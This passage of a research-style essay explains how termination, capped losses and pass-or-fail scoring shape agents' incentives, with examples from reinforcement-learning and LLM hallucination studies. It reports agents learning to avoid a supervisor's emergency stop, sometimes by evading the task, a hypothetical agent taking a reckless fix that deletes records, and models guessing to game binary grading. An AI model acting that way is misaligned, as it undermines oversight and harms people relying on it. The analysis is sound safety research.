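An emergency stop is harder to classify. The episode really ends when a supervisor presses the button, but only because the supervisor chose to press it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that start from an imperfect policy and improve it by learning when a supervisor would stop them. A stop normally earns a reward of −1, and a second part of the objective keeps the agent close to its original policy.

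Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of termination on its own in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft. They set the reward for a stop to zero, so the reward itself gave the agent no reason to change its policy, but they treated each stop as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that a stopped agent loses all the reward it could have collected later, and that this loss outweighed everything else in the objective.

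In this case, termination was a punishment and made the agent too cautious. Other runs in the same study show that an agent can avoid being stopped without doing its job. When the supervisor intervened only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, agents whose only objective was to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. If the agent's continuation value had been negative, we would instead expect it to provoke the supervisor into stopping it.

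Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a time-limit cut-off and keep the reward of −1. The target after a stop becomes −1 + γ·v(s′), so the penalty still signals the supervisor's disapproval, but the agent doesn't also lose the value of its whole future. In one set of tests with this target, their agents succeeded in about 99 per cent of attempts, even when the supervisor's stop came 64 steps late.

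## How do remaining budget and time decide between gambling and caution?

An episode can also end because the agent runs out of something it needs, such as money, fuel or a user's patience. The agent then escapes any loss larger than what it had left, which makes gambling attractive, but it also gives up whatever it could have earned later, which makes caution attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much budget and time the agent has left.

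### A budget that can run out

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) considers a medical trial in which a doctor gives each patient one of several medicines. Each result scores between −1 and 1, and the trial stops if the total falls to a limit that an ethics committee might set. The doctor should try every medicine early on to learn which works best if there is no limit, but should otherwise begin with medicines that already look good, because a bad start would end the trial before anyone could use the results. No strategy is completely safe. Suppose the limit is −5, each failure scores −1, and even the best medicine fails three times in ten. Then in at least one trial in about 400, the first five treatments will all fail and the trial will end.

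No single result in this trial can lose more than 1, so the total can only slightly overshoot the limit. This leaves hardly any excess loss to escape, and the limit mainly encourages caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues extend the model to losses that can be much larger than the budget. Their agent has a budget b that each reward R raises or lowers, and it plays for a fixed number of rounds unless the budget runs out. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) uses the same kind of budget but gives the agent an explicit aversion to ruin, whereas in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model any caution comes only from the agent's wish to keep earning.

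They split the value of an action into two terms:

E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′)·v(b′).

The first is the limited-liability term, which is the expected reward in this round with losses capped at the budget. The second is the survival term, which takes every budget b′ above zero that the action could lead to and multiplies its probability by v(b′), the expected reward from the remaining rounds. An agent that runs out of budget gets nothing from those rounds.

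### The coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two terms with a game. They also gave the game to language models, whose answers are discussed in a later section. A player with a budget of 1 chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays 1. The gold coin wins or loses 10 with equal chance, so its average payoff is zero. The player wants the highest expected final wealth.

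We can solve the game by backward induction. We first find the best choice in the last round for every possible budget, then use those answers to solve the round before it, and so on.

- **One round left.** With a budget b of 10 or less, the gold coin leaves the player with b + 10 or nothing, an average of (b + 10)/2. The silver coin leaves b + 1. The gold coin is better if b is below 8.
- **Two rounds left.** A player with 2 can expect 6.5, whichever coin comes first. A player with 11 does best to flip the gold coin. A win leaves 21, and the silver coin then makes it 22. A loss leaves 1, and a last flip of the gold coin is then worth 5.5. The average is 13.75, compared with 13 from two silver coins.
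- **Three rounds left.** A player with 1 who flips the gold coin has an even chance of reaching 11, so this is worth 13.75/2 = 6.875. The silver coin leads to a budget of 2, which is worth 6.5.

The player should therefore flip the gold coin first, although the silver coin is better on average and carries no risk. A player who follows the complete plan ends with 22 a quarter of the time, 11 an eighth of the time and nothing the other five-eighths of the time.

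If the player had to pay its debts, the silver coin would be the right choice. Three silver coins give a final wealth of 4. Starting with the gold coin leads either to a debt of 9, which ends play, or to a wealth of 11, which two silver coins raise to 13. The average is 2. A principal who has to pay the debts of an agent that follows the complete plan does even worse, with an average of 1.25, because the agent sometimes gambles again.

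With ten rounds left, the silver coin is the better first choice. The table below shows the two terms for a player with a budget of 1. The totals are expected gains, so expected final wealth is higher by 1.

| Rounds left | First coin | Limited-liability term | Survival term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gold | 4.5 | 1.375 | 5.875 |
| 3 | silver | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | gold | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
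| 10 | silver | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The gold coin's advantage in the limited-liability term is always 3.5. The silver coin's advantage in the survival term grows from 3.125 with three rounds left to 4.5 with ten, because a player who goes out early loses more when more rounds remain. For a player with a budget of 1, the gold coin is at least as good a first choice with up to eight rounds left, and the silver coin is better with nine or more.

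A longer game may only delay the gambling. With twelve rounds, the player's best plan is to take the silver coin ten times. That leaves a budget of 11 and two rounds, and the player should then flip the gold coin. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds would conclude that this player was careful.

That late gamble is odd because a loss of 10 would still leave the player with 1, so the cap on losses doesn't affect the flip. On average the flip gains 1 less than the silver coin, but it is still the better choice because of what the player can do afterwards. In the last round, a player with 1 can expect to gain 4.5 by gambling, since it can lose only 1, while a player with 21 can expect to gain only 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the expected gain in the last round never rises with the budget. The survival term usually favours caution, but here it favours the gamble because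 it includes the value of escaping losses later.

### When does the budget stop mattering?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that for every number of rounds left, there is a budget above which the agent ignores the risk of ruin and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs falls as the end approaches. Their proof uses a budget large enough for the agent to survive the largest possible loss in every remaining round. In the coin game with two rounds left, that budget is 20, which is more than the agent needs, since it already prefers the silver coin at any budget above 14.

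Theorem 1 gives a condition for caution at low budgets. Suppose one action always has the best chance of surviving the next round. The agent chooses it if its survival probability is higher than that of any other action by at least

(g + v_max − v_min) / v_max,

where g is the most immediate reward, after the cap on losses, that the agent gives up by playing safe. The highest and lowest values of the remaining rounds, across all budgets above zero, are v_max and v_min. (The theorem as printed defines g with the opposite sign, but the proof needs it this way round.) With ten rounds of the coin game left, g is 3.5 and the remaining nine rounds are worth between 9 and 9.75, so the threshold is about 0.44. The silver coin's chance of survival is higher by 0.5, which is enough to guarantee caution.

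If v_max grows with the number of rounds while the difference between v_max and v_min stays small, the threshold approaches zero. Even a slight improvement in the chance of survival then decides the choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect these conditions in many long tasks, because an agent can usually escape a low budget in a few rounds and then earn steadily. They don't prove that the conditions hold in general, and the agent needs an action that gains on average.

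Theorem 3 covers gambling when the budget is so low that any loss would use it up. Each action's score is its expected gain, with losses counted as zero. The gold coin scores 5 and the silver coin 1. In the last round, the agent is certain to choose the highest-scoring action if that action's lead over every other is at least the budget. With more rounds left, the lead must also cover the future reward that the agent puts at risk.

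The condition is sufficient for gambling but not necessary. In the last round of the coin game, it guarantees gambling only up to a budget of 4, although the agent gambles at any budget below 8. With three rounds left and a budget of 1, the condition requires the gold coin to have a lead of 5. Its lead is only 4, but gambling is still the best choice.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent "risk-seeking" if it chooses the action that scores highest on gains alone, which differs from the usual economic meaning. By this definition, an agent that prefers a certain 6 to an even chance of +5 or −5 is risk-seeking, because the bet scores only 2.5 when the loss counts as zero. So the theorem is about agents that ignore losses, and such agents don't always choose the riskier action.

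### Caution that doesn't help the principal

In the coin game, the silver coin is both the safest choice and the best on average, but in many tasks an agent has to give up expected reward to stay safe. For example, the AI assistant from the first section could also ask the user for more detail, which always adds 1 to the user's satisfaction, while a moderate answer adds 7 on average. When satisfaction is low and the conversation will be long, the assistant repeatedly asks for more detail to build up satisfaction slowly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that the assistant stops giving the risky, very detailed answer between 100 and 200 rounds.

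An agent's concern for its own survival also doesn't make it careful about how much harm it does. With satisfaction at 10, the user leaves if any answer goes wrong. The very detailed answer goes wrong half as often as the moderate one but causes five times as much harm when it does, so its expected harm to the user is two and a half times as large. Because it goes wrong less often, it still gives the assistant a better chance of survival. The limited-liability and survival terms therefore both favour the answer that is worse for the user.

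To test the pattern beyond these examples, Jarne Ornia and colleagues generated a problem with ten random actions, in which a round could gain or lose up to 20. The best action gained 8.11 on average. With very few rounds left, an agent with a low budget expected to gain more than 8.11 per round, only because it didn't bear all of its losses. With more rounds left, it expected less than 8.11 because it chose safer actions that earned less. This shows that the result doesn't need carefully chosen payoffs, though one random problem isn't strong evidence of how common the pattern is.

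Even if a principal and an agent agree about the value of every outcome, they may also disagree about what to do because the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead. Suppose the coin game lasts ten rounds, but the designer limits the agent to planning three rounds ahead, perhaps to save computing time. An agent with a budget of 1 would then flip the gold coin. If the principal has to pay any debts, that first flip lowers the average final wealth from 11 to 5.5, even with perfect play afterwards.

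### When the safe choice also leads to ruin

Caution makes sense in these examples because a careful agent can survive and go on earning. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies the case where it can't. An agent has a position S, its distance from catastrophe at zero. In each step, it chooses between a safe move of fixed size and a risky move that can raise or lower S. The reward for a step is the change in S. If S reaches zero or below, the agent receives a fixed penalty and can never leave that state.

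The agent is risk-neutral and discounts later rewards. Unlike the agent in the coin game, it bears its losses in full, even if the last one takes it far below zero. It then receives the penalty as well.

Chen solved this problem for 495 combinations of payoffs, probabilities, discount factors and other settings. The results depend on whether the agent's prospects are good or bad:

- In growth settings, both moves gain on average, and the risky move gains more. The best policy is to play safe near catastrophe and take risks further away.
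- In decline settings, both moves lose on average, and the risky move loses more. In all 69 of these settings, the best policy is to gamble near catastrophe.

In one of the growth settings, the safe move gains 1, while the risky move gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky move gains 5.1 on average, but the agent plays safe in the 30 positions nearest catastrophe, where a single loss would cause it. The agent gives up an average of 4.1 per step until it is far enough from catastrophe to survive a loss.

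In one of the decline settings, the safe move loses 16. The risky move gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, so it loses 18 on average. The penalty for catastrophe is 100,000, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest catastrophe, where the safe move would ruin it immediately.

At position 10, for example, the safe move leads to catastrophe, and its value is −16 − 0.95 × 100,000 = −95,016. A gamble has a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a win takes the agent to position 40, from which it can make three safe moves before it is ruined. One gamble followed by safe moves is therefore better, with a value of about −89,600. The agent can do slightly better by gambling again whenever it comes close to zero.

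Both moves lose on average, so the agent will eventually be ruined whatever it does. Winning the gamble only postpones the penalty, but discounting makes a later penalty count for less. A penalty of 100,000 counts as 95,000 if it is one step away and about 81,500 if it is four steps away.

This incentive exists only if the penalty is large compared with the losses from carrying on. A win at position 10 delays the penalty, but the agent then loses 16 in each of three more steps. If the penalty were below about 360 and everything else stayed the same, the agent would do better to make the safe move and be ruined at once, which is the incentive to quit early from the previous section. Chen's result for the 69 decline settings therefore doesn't generalize to penalties of every size.

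### Can an agent learn this from experience?

Chen's calculations assume the agent knows the odds, so Chen also trained an agent that had to discover them. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each position and updates its estimates after every step. After 500,000 episodes, the agent's estimates had a correlation with the exact values of 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example. The agent also learned where to play safe and where to gamble.

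This shows that an agent can learn both behaviours from rewards alone, but Chen made the learning fairly easy. The task had only about 1,000 positions and two actions, each episode started from a random position, and the agent chose its action at random half the time. It therefore got plenty of practice near catastrophe. In a more realistic task, an agent might rarely come close to catastrophe during training, and so learn little about how to act there.

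When Chen added noise to the agent's moves, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of the risky move's loss, the agent in the exact solutions still played safe or gambled in nearly the same positions. The model is very simple, though, with a single measure of danger and one kind of catastrophe.

An observer could easily misread these agents' attitude to risk. In the growth example, when the agent is far from catastrophe, losing 30 lowers the value of its position 2.23 times as much as gaining 24 raises it. The ratio would still be 2.14 if the gain and the loss were the same size. Psychologists would call this loss aversion, and Chen cites a well-known estimate of about 2.25 for people. The agent cares about each unit of reward equally, but losses matter more to it because they bring it closer to catastrophe, after which it could gain nothing more. Chen doesn't claim that people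 are loss-averse for the same reason.

Biologists have long made a similar prediction about animals, called the energy budget rule. An animal that finds enough food to maintain its weight should avoid risk, while one that is slowly starving should prefer a variable food source. However, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* notes that many experiments have given this rule only weak support. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* found that, in a panel of adults in France and the United Kingdom, people with few resources were more likely to be either extremely cautious or extremely risk-taking. We might expect this if some of them could still avoid disaster by being careful and others could not, but an association in a survey can't establish the reason.

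### Escaping a loss and postponing ruin

The coin player and the agent in Chen's decline example both gamble when they are close to ruin, but for different reasons. The coin player could be certain of staying in the game by taking the silver coin. It flips the gold coin because, with a budget of 1, it would bear only 1 of a possible loss of 10. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would stop gambling. Discounting doesn't affect its choice, since it counts rewards in every round equally.

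Chen's agent already bears its losses in full, so making it liable for them would change nothing. It gambles because the penalty is certain and a win would delay it. Without discounting, a delay would be worth nothing, and the agent at position 10 would make the safe move. It would receive the penalty of 100,000 either way, but before that it would lose 16 with the safe move and an average of 37.2 if it gambled once and then made safe moves.

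Only Chen's agent is gambling for resurrection in the strict sense, because it faces immediate ruin unless it wins. The coin player accepts a risk of ruin that it could have avoided. The two motives often occur together. The failing bank in an earlier section, for example, gambled partly for the chance to keep its franchise and partly because the insurer would bear any loss.

The difference matters to a designer considering a larger penalty. For the coin player, a larger possible loss changes nothing, because the loss already exceeds the budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues draw the same conclusion about using penalties to discourage bad outcomes, which a later section discusses. In Chen's decline example, a larger penalty for catastrophe can make things worse. At position 10, an agent facing a penalty of 300 makes the safe move, while one facing a penalty of 1,000 gambles.

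Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on the principal. A principal who has to pay the coin player's debts is worse off when the player gambles. A principal who would really suffer the penalty in Chen's example, and who values delay as much as the agent does, should want the agent to gamble too. A few more minutes in the air may matter a great deal to the owner of a failing drone if it could reach open ground in that time. But a designer may have chosen the discount factor only to make training easier, and the principal may gain nothing from the delay. In that case, the agent's gamble adds to the losses before a catastrophe that happens anyway.

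## What does pass-or-fail scoring do to an agent that is behind?

Designers often give an agent a reward of 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. This reward has both a floor and a ceiling, since no failure counts for less than 0 and no success for more than 1. If the agent passes with probability P, its expected reward is

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

The agent therefore does best by maximising its chance of passing, and nothing else about the outcome matters to it.

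Suppose an agent needs 60 points to pass. A safe method scores 50 for certain, and a risky one scores 70 one time in five and nothing otherwise. The risky method averages only 14 points, but the agent chooses it because the safe one can't pass. Now suppose the safe method scores 65 for certain, and the risky one scores 100 nine times in ten and 50 otherwise. The agent chooses the safe method, although the risky one averages 95. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent takes risks only when the safe method would fail.

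The agent is also indifferent between a harmless failure and a destructive one. Suppose a software agent has to fix a bug, and a working fix is worth 1 to the principal. A careful change works with probability 0.30 and does no harm if it fails. A reckless change works with probability 0.35, but if it fails, it deletes records worth 20. The careful change is worth 0.30 to the principal, and the reckless change is worth 0.35 − 0.65 × 20 = −12.65. The agent chooses the reckless change because it is slightly more likely to pass.

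### The gambler's problem

The *Dynamic Programming* chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook describes a gambler who bets on coin flips until he has either $100 or nothing. He can stake any whole number of dollars he has, up to the amount he still needs. On each flip, he wins the amount of his stake with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it. His reward is 1 if he reaches $100 and 0 otherwise.

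Suppose a gambler has $50 and gets no reward unless he reaches $100. A flip loses a fifth of the stake on average, so he would stake nothing if he cared only about his average wealth. But he gets no reward for keeping his $50, and if he stakes it all on one flip, he reaches $100 with probability 0.4.

If he bets $1 at a time, he is almost certain to fail. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the chance of reaching a goal of a dollars from x dollars in this way as

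((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1),

where p is the chance of winning a flip and q = 1 − p. Here q/p is 1.5, x is 50 and a is 100, so the chance is about 1.6 in a billion.

The difference comes from how much the gambler stakes in total. He ends with $100 or nothing, so his average final wealth is 100 times his chance of success. It is also his starting $50 minus a fifth of everything he stakes. Putting the two together gives

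chance of success = (50 − 0.2 × average total staked) / 100.

A single bet of $50 has an expected loss of $10, so the chance of reaching $100 is (50 − 10)/100 = 0.4. Betting $1 at a time takes about 250 flips on average, so the expected loss is almost the whole $50.

### When is it best to bet boldly?

Siegrist took his title from *How to Gamble If You Must* by Dubins, Savage and Sudderth, which opens with someone at a casino who has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning. Dubins and Savage studied a strategy called bold play, in which the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. They proved that when the odds are unfavourable, as in even-money bets with a chance of winning below one half, no other strategy is more likely to reach the goal. If each even-money bet had a 0.4 chance of winning, bold play would turn the $1,000 into $10,000 about 4 per cent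 of the time.

If the odds are favourable, the gambler gains on average from each dollar staked, so he does better with many small bets. The table shows his chance of getting from $50 to $100 if he stakes the same amount on every flip.

| Stake | Chance of success if he wins 40% of flips | Chance of success if he wins 60% of flips |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| $25 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| $10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
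| $1 | 0.0000000016 | almost 1 |

An agent that is behind doesn't always have a reason to make large bets. If its ordinary actions gain on average and it has plenty of time, small bets give it a better chance of passing. But small bets take about 250 flips on average, even when the odds are good. A gambler with $50 and only one flip left has to stake everything, whatever the odds.

Bold play can also stop being the best strategy if the rules change slightly. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) proves that this happens under some limits on bet size. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* describes a debtor whose debt grows with every bet. Bold play isn't always best for him either, even though the growing debt seems to give him a reason to hurry.

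The original problem also has optimal strategies other than bold play. A gambler with $51 can stake $1 first, because if he loses he still has $50 to stake on a single flip. Siegrist's results imply that this gives him exactly the same chance of success as staking $49 at once. Someone who saw only the $1 bet might think he was being careful.

### Guessing when a model doesn't know

A language model that doesn't know an answer is behind in the same sense. Saying "I don't know" is the safe course, but most tests count it as a failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while a model that says it doesn't know is certain to get 0.

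"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that abstaining is never the best response under pass-or-fail grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, often abstained and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini had slightly more right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

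A benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through the developers who use it to choose between models and training methods. *TruthRL* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it changes the reward in training. When a wrong answer and an abstention received the same reward, the model quickly learned to almost never abstain. When a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model still abstained on a meaningful share of questions.

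Guessing does no harm if the principal loses nothing from a wrong answer. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically may want a model to submit every proof that has some chance of being right. The incentive to guess is bad when someone may rely on a wrong answer, because the score leaves out that person's loss.

### How large should the penalty be?

A designer can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score for answering is

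q − L(1 − q).

This is more than the zero it gets for abstaining only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1, one of 75 per cent a penalty of 3, and one of 90 per cent a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the second of these as 2, but the journal version has 3.)

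Clipping can undo this. If a designer sets a penalty of 9 but the training software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the model is penalised only 1, and its threshold for answering falls from 90 to 50 per cent. For an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right, the expected score should be 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should abstain. With clipping, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the model answers. The difference of 3.2 is the expected excess loss, as with any other reward floor.

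The designer can scale all the rewards down by the same factor, which keeps the penalty within bounds and leaves the threshold unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) multiplies every reward by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t.

| Intended threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold after clipping at −1 | Scaled rewards (right, wrong) |
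|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 50% | 0.25, −0.75 |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 0.1, −0.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 0.01, −0.99 |

Another option is to reward abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, the model again does best to answer only when its confidence is above t. The rewards then all lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to the usual range has no effect.

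### Does it help to state the penalty?

The right threshold depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a false claim about how many people a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. They propose that each test question include its scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

They tested this on four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more often at higher stated thresholds, but not often enough. All four scored below zero at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. By the rule above, this means that fewer than 75 per cent of each model's answers were right at the first threshold, and fewer than 90 per cent at the second.

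The researchers also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the questions stated the scoring, a version of the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty for errors, that version picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

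### Training models to abstain

A model could instead learn the threshold in training. According to He and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had earlier tried this by putting a confidence target in each question and applying the matching penalty. The model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target.

He and colleagues trace much of this failure to normalising the rewards within each group of attempts at a question. If a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by their standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. For example, if a model abstains three times and gives one wrong answer, the wrong answer's normalised reward is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Few groups contained a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention together, so the model had little chance to learn that one penalty was larger than another.

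Their own method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its full size, which can make training unstable when the target is high. They therefore start with the full penalties and gradually move to the scaled rewards described above. Scaling doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy harder to learn. When they used the scaled rewards from the start, the model hardly learned to distinguish the targets.

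The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The models they trained with earlier methods, including TruthRL's, behaved almost the same whatever the target.

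This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to different penalties, but the model still fell short of the highest target. It did worst on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, getting fewer than 5 per cent right when it had to answer all of them. Its accuracy was still an average of 38 percentage points below the target when it was free to abstain. A penalty can make a model answer only when it is confident, but this doesn't help much if its confident answers are wrong.

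Pass-or-fail rewards can also teach abstention if abstaining doesn't count as a failure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward that favoured expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2 per cent of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5 per cent in GPQA, a test of difficult science. Most were questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which discouraged it from abstaining on questions it could already answer.

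### Do penalties make models too reticent?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that always abstained would be useless, even though it would never make an error. The main objection to penalties for errors is that they make models abstain too often.

Some loss of right answers is unavoidable, because a model facing a penalty of 9 should withhold an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right. Multiplying the averages that He and colleagues report gives a rough estimate of the effect. When the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, right answers fell from about 55 to 41 per cent of all questions, and wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 per cent. The change is worthwhile for a principal who loses at least as much from a wrong answer as they gain from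 a right one. At the 90 per cent target, the model arguably still answered too often, since only 81 per cent of its answers were right.

The model also kept most of its ability to answer correctly. When He and colleagues set the target to zero, which tells the model always to answer, it got 57.4 per cent of questions right, compared with 58.2 per cent for a model trained with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models.

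There is stronger evidence that penalties can interfere with learning. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, the groups of responses that taught the model about abstaining mostly contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scored higher in these groups, so the model learned to abstain before it had found the right answers. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and found that it could prevent any gain in accuracy. The pendulum controller that fell on purpose had a similar problem.

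Once a model abstains in every attempt at a question, it is hard to train it to answer again, because all the attempts earn the same reward and comparing them provides no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also studies this kind of collapse. But a penalty doesn't always lead to it. *TruthRL* used the same three rewards, and abstention rose on some groups of questions and fell on others.

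Some researchers have tried to prevent the collapse by changing the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, estimates how often a model that can't abstain would get each question right. It then gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions, and reduces that reward when the model abstains too often.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) rewards a model for replying "No Answer" only if the question really has no answer. This discourages needless abstention, but it also brings back some of the incentive to guess. Suppose a model estimates a 30 per cent chance that a question has no answer and a 40 per cent chance that its best answer is right. If a correct abstention and a correct answer each earn 1, the expected reward is 0.3 for abstaining and 0.4 for answering, so the model answers even though it is more likely to be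 wrong than right.

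## Do people and language models gamble more when their losses are capped?

To find out whether people and language models respond to a cap on losses, an experimenter has to offer them the same gamble with and without the cap. Suppose the choice is between a certain 2 and an even chance of winning or losing 10. Someone who enjoys risk may gamble both times, and someone who is bad at arithmetic may make the same mistake both times. Someone who responds to the cap will take the certain 2 when the whole loss counts, but gamble when losses stop at 4.

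The wording should otherwise stay the same, since people often choose differently when the same gamble is described differently. Who bears the excess loss also matters, because people may gamble less if another person has to pay.

### People who share their losses

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, gave students in Magdeburg 150 cents in each of ten rounds, of which they could lose 100. A student could spend up to 50 cents on prevention, and each cent reduced the chance of the loss by two percentage points. Under full liability, each cent of prevention saved the student 2 cents on average, so the best choice was to spend all 50 and be certain of keeping 100. In the "safety net" version, groups of four shared all their losses equally. Each cent of prevention then saved the student who paid for it only half a cent on average, so a selfish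 student would spend nothing. If all four spent nothing, each would end the round with 50 cents.

The students took more risk with the safety net, but the difference was much smaller than the theory predicts. Average spending on prevention was between 25 and 50 cents in both versions. Students took some bad risks even in the full-liability version, where they bore the whole loss. Without that comparison, an experimenter might have blamed the safety net for all of the risk-taking.

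Concern for the group seems to have restrained the students. They tended to spend more on prevention after a loss, and they also spent more than in a third version, where each cent spent reduced the shared loss by a fixed 2 cents and chance played no part. The selfish choice in that version was also to spend nothing. But their restraint weakened over the rounds. The students also played repeatedly with the same three partners, whereas a bank's shareholders have no such relationship with a deposit insurer.

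*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2021) came closer to a clean test. Participants had €8 per round and chose how much of it to invest. A successful investment gained 75 per cent. A failed one cost the investor the whole amount under full liability, but only a quarter of it under limited liability. A risk-neutral investor should therefore invest only if the chance of success is above 57 per cent under full liability, or above 25 per cent under limited liability.

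Participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, and the investment succeeded if most of the dots were red. They then estimated the chance of success and decided how much to invest. The researchers could show each participant an equivalent investment under both rules by rearranging the same number of red dots. Participants didn't learn their results until the end, so they couldn't adjust to earlier wins and losses.

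The same people invested more under limited liability when another participant had to pay the other three-quarters of the loss. They also became more optimistic about equivalent grids, and this optimism accounted for more than a third of the extra investment. Participants invested less when nobody else had to pay. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that participants persuaded themselves that an investment was good so they could justify the risk to someone else.

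The role of beliefs is less certain than the increase in risk-taking. In an earlier series of experiments, Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) found that limited liability made investors willing to take more risk without changing their beliefs. Neither result shows how people would respond to a hard floor. Participants in the 2021 experiment bore a quarter of the loss on every euro they invested, whereas with a floor they would bear none of the loss on further euros once they had reached it. A floor might therefore have a larger effect on big investments.

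A cap doesn't always make people careless, though. In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016) had participants decide how much a firm should spend to make a technological disaster less likely. When participants knew the odds, they spent a lot on average even under limited liability, as the theory behind the experiment had predicted. They spent less when the odds were unclear. A cap can encourage prevention because a firm that would lose everything in a disaster would also lose any money it had saved by spending less on prevention. If the chance of disaster is 40 per cent, spending a euro on prevention leaves such a firm with less money only in the 60 per cent of cases where no disaster happens.

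### Language models and the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues described their coin game to five language models and asked each model which coin it would flip first. The player starts with $1. The gold coin is the better first choice with three rounds left, and the silver coin is better with ten. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers normally told the models to compute for as long as they needed, but in a second version of the three-round prompt they told the reasoning models to answer quickly and intuitively.

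| Model | Three rounds | Three rounds, answering fast | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | gold | silver | silver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | gold | silver | silver |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | gold | silver | silver |
| GPT-4o | silver | not asked | silver |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | silver | not asked | silver |

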